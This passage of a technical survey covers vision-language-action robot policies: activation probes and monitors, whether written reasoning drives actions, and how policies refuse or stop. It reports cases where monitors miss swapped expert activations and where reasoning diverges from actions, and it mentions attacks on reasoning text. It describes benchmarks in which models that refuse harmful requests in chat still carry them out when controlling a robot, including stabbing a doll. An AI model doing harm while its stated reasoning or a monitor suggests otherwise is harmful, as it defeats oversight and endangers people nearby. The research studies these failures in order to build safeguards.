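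A reconstruction can be accurate overall and still omit information the robot needs. Replacing the π0.5 expert's activations with reconstructions made separately for each action position lowered average success on LIBERO from 90% to 81%. Averaging over the 50 positions first lowered it to 3%, even though the autoencoder still accounted for over 95% of the variance. Averaging presumably removed differences between the actions in a chunk, which are small in total but necessary for the movement.

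The method worked better with a regression head than with a token head. In the original OpenVLA, which uses a token head, inserting a reconstruction caused total failure at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a regression head, kept a 99.2% success rate in one test and averaged 80% across layers in another. Grant and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors that make the token head choose the wrong bin, which then affects the tokens that follow. But neighboring bins stand for nearly the same command, so the errors probably moved some choices to distant bins. OpenVLA-OFT also differs in its fine-tuning and chunk length, which may contribute to the gap.

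This problem affects editing but not monitoring, because a monitor can read sparse features without writing anything back. But it is hard to check whether a feature matters without editing it. Removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. Some of those features may be irrelevant, while others may have duplicates that produce the same effect.

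### The goal in the backbone, the path in the expert

To see what the expert's activations control, Grant and colleagues recorded them during one task and inserted them into the expert's last two layers during another. They then checked which task's commands the robot's commands resembled more, leaving out near ties. On π0.5, the commands were closer to those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time over 1,968 runs, and the robot completed the task it was supposed to be doing in only 2.6% of them. With random activations of the same size, the commands were closer to those of the recorded task about 46% to 50% of the time, as chance would predict.

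Other policies were less uniform. OpenVLA-OFT scored 96.4%, or 77.9% with near ties included. SmolVLA scored 78.6% when the team replaced activations in its expert and 25.6% when they replaced them in its backbone. Replacing the expert's activations sent the arm to the wrong place, while replacing the backbone's tended to make it stall.

They repeated the π0.5 experiment on a real UR10e arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without the inserted activations. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. The expert's late activations therefore seem to encode a path to a location more than the goal of grasping an object.

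This is a problem for a monitor that reads only the backbone. In π0.5, the expert uses the backbone's features, but the backbone receives nothing from the expert. Replacing the expert's activations therefore doesn't change the backbone's response to the current image, so a backbone probe would still indicate the instructed goal while the arm moved towards another one.

The backbone's goal information does matter in normal use. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words, which cut success to 12 of 150 runs. Adding a single "goal" direction to an early backbone layer raised it to 113, compared with 139 for the true instruction and 6 for a random direction. The scene had several possible goals, but they didn't test whether the edit could override a competing instruction. A similar edit barely helped OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate expert.

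Information that can be decoded from a policy's internals may also have no effect on its behavior. A linear probe on the late layers of each VLA identified the category of prompt, such as normal, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of its runs on the Object suite, where the scene largely reveals the task, but 12% on the Goal suite, where one scene allows ten different goals.

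Grant and colleagues read too much into the probe's accuracy when they take it as evidence that the policies' grounding in language is intact, since telling a negated prompt from a normal one is much easier than identifying the object the arm will reach for. The result does show that a monitor could detect "don't" in a policy's activations even when the policy is about to ignore it.

### Language inside the action expert

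In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined where instructions affect the experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions. Some changes were mild, such as substituting a synonym or a broader word ("fruit" for "apple"). Others reversed a direction, named an object that wasn't there, or removed the text.

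Their main method, activation patching, runs the policy on the altered instruction but restores one layer's activations from the original run. If the velocity error changes a lot, that layer carries information that affects the action. They also used a faster approximation based on gradients:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \cdot \nabla_a L$$

Reversing directions had some of the largest effects, while naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, the language effects were strongest in the early layers and matched the pattern of layers where the expert takes input from the backbone. In π0.5, whose expert shares attention with the backbone throughout, they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. The models also have different backbones and training data, so Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis.

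For GR00T, reversing a direction strongly affected the predicted action but barely changed the overall similarity structure of the activations. A monitor that detects only large shifts in the activations could therefore miss a change from "left" to "right". The gradient shortcut was also unreliable across models. Its estimates correlated with the true patching effects at 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, so it may work on one expert but give misleading results on another.

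The study measured errors against the original demonstration. If an altered instruction said "right" and the policy correctly went right, that still counted as an error. The results therefore show that words influence the expert, but not that the policy interprets them correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi didn't run the robot to see what it would do.

### Measuring progress

A monitor can also estimate how far along a task is. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, trained a linear probe on π0.5's backbone to predict the fraction of time remaining, using only successful demonstrations. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is the prediction at step $t$ and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run, the failure score is

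$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

If successful runs average 200 steps, about half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold.

The probe's tests covered 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, and 120 runs of a real Franka arm. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. A whole-run score uses the highest value in the run. A moment score checks each step against the point where a person judged that the run had failed. For SAFE, the probe trained on labeled failures, the table shows the version without memory.

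| Test | Progress Probe | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, whole runs | 0.909 | 0.930 |
| Simulation, moments | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| Simulation, whole runs, new tasks | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| Simulation, moments, new tasks | 0.794 | 0.866 |
| Real arm, moments | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, moments, new tasks | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The probe adds 0.026 milliseconds per prediction, while Robometer, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video, takes about 550 milliseconds. But the probe's warnings often come late. With false alarms limited to 5%, it had detected none of the simulated failures by a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway, and 64% by the end.

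The whole-run figures may overstate the probe's performance, because its score tends to rise in any run that lasts much longer than average, as failed runs usually do.

Results on the real arm also varied widely. On the coffee-bean pouring task, the probe scored 0.26, worse than chance, after training on all six tasks, but 0.84 when that task was left out of training. Each task had only 20 test runs, so neither figure is very reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill may occupy too little of the image to change the activations much.

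A similar probe on PaliGemma, which had not yet had any robot training, also detected failures well, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.93 for π0.5. Much of the signal therefore comes from recognizing how the scene looks at each stage of the task. That can reveal that a robot is stuck, but not where its arm will go next. Information about the arm's next movement is more likely to be in the action expert, which Bhardwaj and colleagues leave for future work.

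### Actions written as ordinary language

Some developers make the policy's output readable from the start. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes VLM2VLA, a policy that writes its commands as ordinary text. It first lists subtasks, then describes a movement such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally writes the numbers for the robot to execute. An overseer can read all of this before the arm moves.

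As a control, the team trained the same model with the digits replaced by ten rarely used tokens. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of a cartoon character, the version with ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of trials and the control in 30%. Readable numbers may therefore help the policy use what its language model has already learned.

This approach makes the system slow, with a median of 6.1 seconds per cycle. The system also controls only the gripper's position, not its rotation, and relies on a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to detect when each subtask is finished.

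The final numbers are the commands themselves, but the description of the movement may not match them. In the team's formulation, the operator's instruction reaches the later stages only through the subtask text, so those stages depend on that text. But the model also receives the camera image at every stage and could output numbers that don't fit its description. A simple program could check whether "move left" comes with leftward commands, but not whether the description caused them.

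### Does written reasoning move the robot?

Other policies write a short chain of reasoning and then produce actions in a less readable form. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) presents one such policy and argues that training on demonstrations alone can't guarantee that the text influences the action. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested that policy by swapping the names of objects. "Turn on the stove", for example, might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made the swap in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran each version 600 times on LIBERO's Goal suite:

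| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Policy's own, from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | From the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success by almost 48 points, so the reasoning text clearly influences the robot's motion. But it doesn't fully determine the motion. Success was still 38 points below normal, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points before the experiment. When only the reasoning was wrong, the robot still completed the original task about three quarters of the time, even though anyone reading the text would have expected it to act on the wrong object.

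The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Most of the substitute objects weren't in the scene, which may have made the false text easier to ignore. The edited reasoning was also formatted slightly differently from the model's own. On the three other suites, where the scene reveals more of the task, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points.

The influence of reasoning text varies between policies. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. The robot followed the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never carried out the instructed task. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also finds that reasoning written before acting strongly affects the decision, and that it can make strong policies perform worse. The paper's alternative is to predict the action first and explain it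 afterwards, which protects the action from bad reasoning but means the explanation can't have caused the action.

A policy's actions can improve without its explanations improving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving policy, on 200 scenes. Further training often brought the predicted path closer to a human driver's even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

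*Do What You Say* (2025) calls a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the result of its actions a "faithfulness gap", and proposes checking the two against each other while the robot runs. Foutter and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't prove the stated reason led to the action, because a policy could choose its action another way and still write a plausible reason for it. A stronger test is to change the thing the policy gives as its reason and see whether the action changes too. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the image.

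Attackers can also target written reasoning, as *TRAP* (2026) did with an adversarial patch. Someone with access to the software between the reasoning and the action could rewrite the text directly. Trinh and colleagues note that safeguards that screen the operator's instruction don't check the reasoning that follows it.

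## Whether a robot policy can refuse or stop

Detecting a dangerous request helps only if the robot then doesn't carry it out. Unlike a chatbot, which can decline in a sentence, a robot has to decline through its movements, or another part of the system has to keep the commands from reaching the motors.

In principle, the action head affects how easily a policy can refuse. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes a token head as using the language model's own output layer, so the policy could produce "I can't do that". A regression, diffusion or flow-matching head outputs only numbers, none of which means "no". A policy with one of these heads can only hold still, retreat to a safe position, or hand over to a person or another controller. Holding still is also ambiguous, because the robot may have refused, be stuck, or be under an attack such as FreezeVLA.

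### A word for "no"

OpenVLA keeps nearly all of Llama 2's vocabulary, so it still has the words to refuse, but its robot training teaches it to output only action tokens. Each demonstration makes those tokens more likely and all others less likely, including the words of a refusal. The control software would also have to recognize a written refusal, since it normally expects seven action tokens.

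Conversely, a policy with a continuous head can refuse if the network that feeds the head can output a symbol for "no". *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places a language model above a diffusion policy and trains the language model to end each reply with one of two special markers, one that passes the request to the diffusion policy and one that rejects it. The training set includes over 14,000 defective instructions, such as a request to push an orange block when the scene has none. Others ask for something unsafe, nonsensical or beyond the arm's reach.

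Song and colleagues report a success rate 14.5% higher than that of other methods, counting only the ordinary tasks that follow a defective instruction. The figure therefore measures how well the robot carries on after such an instruction, not how often it refuses one.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes another design that leaves the action head unchanged. A separate language policy adjusts instructions before they reach an unmodified VLA, and can refuse. Because both designs make the decision before the action head runs, they could work with any type of head.

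### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A written refusal doesn't guarantee a safe action, even when the same model writes the robot's commands. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied language models that plan a robot's movements by writing a reply to the user and a command for the control software. In one example, a model apologized in its reply to a violent request but still wrote the harmful command. The paper attributes the mismatch to safety training that covers conversation better than code-like output.

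These systems are planners, not VLAs, so they have no action head in this report's sense. But they show why a shared vocabulary for text and actions isn't enough to make a refusal stop the robot. A token policy could likewise produce a refusal followed by action tokens, and the arm would move unless the software blocked actions after a refusal.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, measured this gap with a benchmark called RoboHarm. They gave seven leading language models five unsafe tasks and changed only how each model responded. In one task, the model has to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In another, it has to stab an object that turns out to be a baby doll. These are the refusal rates from text requests and a simulated two-armed robot:

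| What the model produces | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Advice to a user who asks for instructions | 73% |
| A plan, after being told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| A program that calls movement functions | 25% |
| Gripper positions, chosen from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper positions, with the objects also named in text | 18% |
| Joint angles, chosen from camera images | 19% |

Naming the objects made no difference, so the drop in refusals isn't just a failure to recognize them. With the objects named, the models refused to plan the compressed-air task in 51 of 70 text samples but never refused it when they controlled the gripper.

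The drop in refusals had already appeared when the models wrote programs. This fits with *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 language models on harmful instructions for a medical robot and suggests that having to write structured commands may itself weaken refusal.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical robot with six of the models. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 76% and 100% of the text requests, but they refused none of their 201 trials on the robot. Recordings showed that the models sometimes failed because they misidentified an object, and sometimes because they named it correctly but didn't work out what would happen. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the doll and stabbed it anyway.

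Each task had only one wording, and a language model labeled the simulated results, so the exact rates are uncertain. RoboHarm also includes no VLAs and can't rank action heads. It does show that a model that refuses when asked for advice can fail to refuse when its output is movement.

### Refusal demonstrations for π0

VLAs usually learn from demonstrations in which the robot does what it is told. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some demonstrations show the robot declining. The benchmark pairs each unsafe scene with safe twins that require the same kind of movement. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray (safe) or on a cooktop (unsafe). A robot that can do the safe task should also be able to do the unsafe one, so a difference in its performance on the two reflects judgment more than skill.

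As four VLAs got better at safe tasks through fine-tuning on safe demonstrations only, they also completed more of the unsafe tasks. This held for the regression heads of OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter, the token head of NORA and the flow-matching head of π0.

They then trained a second version of π0 with an equal number of refusal demonstrations added. Software generated these automatically. In each one, the arm receives an unsafe instruction, starts the task, moves towards the objects, and returns to its home position before the dangerous step. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm completed the task:

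| Task family | Safe, no refusal data | Unsafe, no refusal data | Safe, with refusal data | Unsafe, with refusal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
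| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Without refusal data, π0 completed the unsafe tasks 86% as often as the safe ones. With refusal data, it completed 2 of 500 unsafe runs, and its average success on safe tasks did not fall.

Both versions have the same backbone, flow-matching head and safe demonstrations. A continuous head can therefore learn to refuse without a symbol for "no", and π0's earlier failure came from its training data. VLA-Adapter, which has a regression head, showed the same pattern in simulation, where its unsafe completion rate fell from 22% to 1%.

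The experiment doesn't show which action head learns refusals best, because the four policies also differ in backbone, size and fine-tuning method. Chen and colleagues report results with refusal data for only two of them. The refusal demonstrations come from the same scenario generator as the tests, so the policy may have learned to recognize particular unsafe combinations. Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved paired scenarios that looked and sounded alike, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object.

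### When the demonstrations conflict

The action head could matter more when the policy can't tell a safe request from a nearly identical unsafe one. Suppose the arm stays still (a command of 0) in 60% of similar demonstrations and moves by 0.30 in the other 40%.

An L1 regression head would output the median, 0, so the arm would stay still. A head trained with squared error would output the mean, 0.12, so the arm would perform a slower version of the unsafe movement. A well-trained flow-matching head would output 0 in about 60% of samples and 0.30 in the rest.

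Sampling also means that the policy has to refuse repeatedly. If a flow-matching head holds still in 99% of its samples and the robot replans 50 times, the chance that it never moves is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

This assumes the samples are independent. One stray movement might not complete the task, but it could bring the arm closer and make the next movement more likely. A token head has the same problem if it samples its tokens, but not if it always takes the most likely token and the scene stays the same.

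These are predictions based on how the heads train, not experimental results. A direct test would be to fine-tune Kim and colleagues' three versions of OpenVLA, which have binned, regression and diffusion heads, on the same safe and refusal demonstrations, then compare how often and how consistently the robot refuses with each head.

### Low harm from clumsy policies

A robot may fail an unsafe task without having refused it. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether a policy reached a commit state, in which the arm or the object is in position for the harm to happen. A robot that carries out most of a hazardous task and then drops the object still counts as having committed.

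NORA completed the unsafe outlet task slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% of runs compared with 36%), but it reached the commit state more often (62% compared with 46%). Its lower completion rate therefore reflects more failures at the last step and doesn't show that it was safer. Averaged over the simulated tasks, π0 completed 33% of unsafe runs and reached the commit state in 61%. With refusal data, these rates fell to 4% and 6%. Poorer execution can't explain both drops, especially since success on the safe tasks stayed at 36%.

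*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) found the same problem in a wider range of household scenes. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 simulated scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, and 12 safe scenes for comparison. Some instructions sound harmless, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the way of the door.

A VLA can't refuse in words, so they counted a run as a refusal if the gripper stayed within 3 cm of its starting point and touched nothing. Their fine-tuning data showed the actions and targets used in the tests but contained no hazards and no refusals. The table averages three rewordings of each instruction:

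| Policy | Head | Stayed still, released version | Caused harm, released version | Caused harm, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Token | 4.4% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 0% | 2.9% | Not tested |
| π0 | Flow matching | 0% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 0% | 19.0% | 34.6% |

The original OpenVLA was the only policy that ever stayed still, but it also completed none of the safe scenes, so it probably wasn't responding to danger. The fine-tuned OpenVLA never stayed still, and neither did a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety, which caused harm in 20.9% of runs.

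The policies in the table use three kinds of head, but they also differ in backbone, training history and skill. A policy that can't turn on a stove will look safe in every scene where turning it on would start a fire.

LBJ-Bench also tested twelve vision-language models that controlled the robot through a small set of commands, one of which was "refuse". When Chang and colleagues asked the models whether an instruction was risky, ten answered yes more than 87% of the time. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of runs, and the average refusal rate was 27%. A reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised the average to 37%. The "refuse" command was available in every run, so the main obstacle was getting the models to use it.

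### Harmful intent after robot training

A harmless-looking task can also have a harmful purpose. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached harmful reasons to five kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They worded each reason three ways, from implied to blunt, and paired it with a harmless reason of similar length.

π0.5 completed 95% to 97% of the tasks at every level, compared with 97% when the reason was harmless. OpenVLA-OFT seemed safer because it completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached. But those runs included harmless reasons too. With the plain instruction, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, so the extra sentence had confused it. A test that used only harmful reasons would have given it a perfect safety score.

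Karne and Balaji then tested whether a monitor could detect the harmful purpose from the policy's activations. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions and measured the area under the ROC curve on tasks left out of training.

The probes detected harmful instructions almost perfectly in the language models and vision-language models underlying the two policies. After robot training, their scores on instructions that implied harm fell by 0.27 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 for π0.5, while their scores on instructions that stated the harm directly fell by 0.14 and 0.03, respectively. When set to raise few false alarms, the π0.5 probe flagged only 12% to 16% of the harmful instructions.

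The near-perfect scores before robot training may partly reflect vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words scored at least 0.97. Vocabulary can't explain the drop after training, because all the models received the same text, but the information may have moved to layers that the probes didn't cover or become harder for a linear probe to read. Both policies had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the drop may come from that step and not from robot training in general.

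The probe scores fell in both a policy with a regression head and one with a flow-matching head, so the problem isn't limited to one type of head. The two policies also differ in backbone and training data, so the head may not be why the drops differ in size.

Text filters also did poorly. When the harm was only implied, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged between 0% and 6% of instructions, while human annotators recognized the harm in 82%. Chen and colleagues tried a separate vision-language model that checks each request against the scene and replaces the policy's action with a hold if it finds a danger. This filter works with any action head. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no hazards to property, such as throwing away a ring.

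### Starting without being asked

Some policies move even when given no task. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. All six generate their actions from random noise. Each policy ran 200 times and moved in every run. Five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, with π0.5 the highest. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task but usually moved its arm towards the stove.

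The training data are a likely cause. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished the task, and some developers also delete the moments when the arm is still. The policy is therefore never trained on an example in which the right response is to wait.

Jang and colleagues gave two GR00T policies impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", and the policies completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs. When the instruction named a different task that was possible in the scene, the policies did that task at least 92% of the time, so the instruction determined which task they did but not whether they started one.

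Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to add "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, but this never stopped any of the policies.

The second was a gate that checks whether the instruction affects the policy's first action chunk. The policy predicts one chunk for the instruction $\ell$ and another for an empty string, both from the same starting noise. The gate then measures the distance between them:

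$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\frac{a_{k,j}(\ell)-a_{k,j}(\varnothing)}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_{k,j}$ is command $j$ in action $k$, $K$ is the length of the chunk and $\sigma_j$ is the command's usual spread. The arm holds still if $d$ is below a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the distances that result from changing only the starting noise.

For one of the GR00T policies, the median distance was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for real instructions, so a threshold of 1.18 separated the two easily. The gate worked on five of the six policies but failed on π0.5, where it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of nonsense ones. A regression head has no starting noise, so its threshold would need another basis, and Jang and colleagues didn't test one.

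The third remedy was to fine-tune GR00T on examples that paired an empty or meaningless instruction with no arm movement. Of three versions trained from different random seeds, none completed a task when given such an instruction, but in two of them the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more. An error of 0.17 mm per step in the same direction adds up to 5 cm over 300 steps. A token head could avoid this drift by outputting its no-movement token at every step, whereas a continuous head has to keep hundreds of outputs very close to zero.

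The fine-tuned versions also started acting whenever an instruction sounded like a task. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, they completed a different task in 66% to 70% of runs, slightly more often than the version without this training. They had learned to recognize meaningless instructions but not to check whether a request makes sense in the scene.

### Stopping midway

Most tests of refusal begin before the robot has moved, but a danger may appear later, for example when a child reaches towards the stove. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy that refuses a task at the start will also stop one in progress. In simulation, the original OpenVLA-OFT began a task, then a version trained not to do that task took over.

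One version was trained on HazardArena-style demonstrations in which the arm returns home. It never turned on the stove when it controlled the robot from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of runs when it took over early in the task and in every run when it took over midway. This is probably because the training demonstrations for this task interrupted the arm before it touched the stove.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, called SAFI, teaches the policy to hold still at every stage of a forbidden task. Its training target sets the arm's movement to zero and repeats the demonstrated gripper command, so a closed gripper stays closed. The policy's outputs are on a rescaled range, in which the target for "no movement" in command $j$ is

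$$h_j = -\frac{u_j + l_j}{u_j - l_j}$$

where $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that command in the training data. If these are -0.5 and 0.9, the target is about -0.29. An output of 0 would move the arm by 0.2, so a network that simply outputs zeros doesn't necessarily stand still.

Training combines this target with the original demonstrations for all the other tasks. After a takeover, the original policy finished the forbidden task in 99.7% of runs, the return-home version in 11.6% and SAFI in 1.3%. SAFI still succeeded at 93% to 97% of the permitted tasks.

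The result depended on training the policy with examples from the middle of the task. When Liu and colleagues taught it to hold still only in moments before the gripper closed, it refused from the start but finished at least 98.7% of tasks after a takeover. As with π0 in HazardArena, the behavior depended on the training data, here in a policy with a regression head. The researchers tested no other head, used one training seed and ran no trials on a physical robot.

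Language models that control robots also seem to check for safety mainly at the beginning of a task. In RoboHarm's physical trials, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started. In LBJ-Bench, 88% of safety refusals came at the model's first decision.

### Holding still with something in the gripper

Whether a stop is safe depends on what the robot is doing. When the return-home version took over while the arm was carrying a wine bottle to a rack, it never finished the task, but a drop or fall occurred in 65% of runs. A benchmark that recorded only task completion would have scored every run as a successful refusal.

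The fallback itself can make the robot drop an object. Jang and colleagues' gate holds the arm still with the gripper open. This is harmless at the start of a task, when the gripper is empty, but halfway through it would release whatever the robot was carrying. Returning the arm to its home position moves the object with it. In two of Liu and colleagues' test suites, this left the object an average of 27.6 cm from its position at takeover, compared with 3.1 cm under SAFI. Moving the object that far could be dangerous if it were a knife or a pan of hot oil.

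Keeping the gripper closed and the arm still avoids both problems but isn't always safe. A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan above someone's hand leaves the person in danger, and one that freezes with a tilted container may keep pouring. Geometric safety filters can keep the arm away from obstacles, but they don't by themselves determine what to do with a held object. Liu and colleagues used SAFI only for tasks in which a scripted hold had already proved safe. Even in those tasks, the grip sometimes failed over time under SAFI. In one task, the gripper was still touching the bowl in 72.5% of runs after 220 steps but in only 32.5% after 440.

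Liu and colleagues suggest teaching other responses, such as setting the object down or withdrawing from contact. Any of the four heads can represent these movements. But the policy would need demonstrations of them from many points in a task, and a way to tell which one suits the situation.

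## Putting safety constraints into action generation

Training can make a policy more likely to refuse or stop, but it doesn't set a firm limit on how the arm moves. Engineers can add such a limit with separate software that checks each movement against a rule. The action head determines where that software can intervene. With a token head, the software can rule out unsafe tokens before one is selected. With a diffusion or flow-matching head, it can correct the action chunk between denoising steps. With any head, including a regression head, it can adjust the finished command before the motors receive it.

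### Ruling out tokens

Developers of language models already use constrained decoding to keep text in a required format. If a program expects a date, for example, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that can't continue a valid date. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to policies that steer a mobile robot. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* explains that a text checker can judge the tokens themselves, but many rules for robots concern where the robot goes. The software therefore has to simulate each candidate action with a model of how the robot moves.

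Kapoor and colleagues tested two versions on three navigation policies, SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe. One version removes every action whose predicted result breaks the rule, and the other reweights actions by how well their predicted results satisfy it.

In the obstacle example, suppose a token head gives a probability of 0.45 to each of bins 76 and 179, which stand for the two safe routes. It spreads the other 0.10 over bins 102 to 153, which cover commands from about -0.2 to 0.2 and send the arm into the obstacle. Masking sets the probabilities of those 52 bins to zero and divides the rest by 0.90, so each safe route ends up with a probability of 0.5.

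Down-weighting leaves some risk. If the software multiplies the weight of every safe bin by 20, the central bins keep about 0.55% of the probability. Over 50 independent token samples, the policy would have a 24% chance of picking a central bin at least once.

Masking has a different weakness. If the head had put 98% of its probability on the masked central bins, the software would have to choose from the remaining 2%, and training may have done little to make those choices sensible. Logging the share of probability that the mask removes would be useful, because a large share means that the policy strongly favored actions the rule forbids.

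### Rules about time

Both teams that constrain tokens write their rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. The basic unit is a comparison such as "the distance to the vase is more than 0.10 m". Temporal operators specify when the comparison must hold. $G_{[a,b]}$ means "always between times $a$ and $b$", $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at least once between $a$ and $b$", and $U_{[a,b]}$ means one condition must hold until another becomes true in that interval.

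STL also gives each path a robustness score $\rho$, which is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a single comparison, the score is the margin. The time operators take the worst or best margin in the interval:

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\phi, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\phi, t'), \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\phi, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\phi, t')$$

If the robot's distances from the vase over three steps are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.13 m, they exceed the 0.10 m limit by 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03 m. The score for "always more than 0.10 m away" is the smallest of these margins, 0.03.

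*SafeDec* predicts only one step ahead. This is enough for a rule such as "never enter the bedroom", but not for "reach a charger within 60 steps", because looking one step ahead rarely shows whether the robot can still arrive in time. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, March 2026) adds a second policy trained only to satisfy the rule. For each candidate action, the method simulates taking that action and then following the second policy until the deadline. It allows the action if the whole path satisfies the rule.

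Suppose the charger is 8 m straight ahead and the robot moves 0.2 m per step, so it needs 40 of its 60 steps. Each step backwards uses one step and adds another to the journey. After ten steps backwards, the robot has 50 steps left and needs all 50, so the software allows only the forward action.

With $S$ as the set of allowed actions and $\pi$ as the policy's original probabilities, the new probabilities are

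$$\pi^*(a_i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(a_i)}{\sum_{a_j \in S} \pi(a_j)} & \text{if } a_i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that removes all the forbidden actions. The calculation is the same as masking the central bins in the obstacle example, but their method adds a better way of deciding which actions to mask.

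The method was tested on the same three policies in simulated homes. In one test, the robot had to find an alarm clock under a rule that it must reach a charger within 150 steps, stay docked for ten steps and never enter the bedroom. The unmodified FLaRe policy went straight to the clock in the bedroom. With the rule enforced, the robot docked and then found another clock in the bathroom.

In a larger test, the robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. The constrained policies satisfied the rule in all 200 runs of every setup. The unmodified policies never did, but they had no information about the rule, so the more useful comparison is how often the robot still found the laptop:

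| Policy | No constraint | First rule-following policy | Second rule-following policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC, which learned only by imitating demonstrations, lost the most task performance. PoliFormer learned from scratch through reinforcement learning and FLaRe was refined with it, so both had practice recovering from their own mistakes. Many of the VLAs in earlier sections learned mainly from demonstrations, like SPOC, so they may also lose a lot of task performance under a strict rule. The loss also depends on the second policy, because a more cautious one rejects more actions.

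### Limits on several axes

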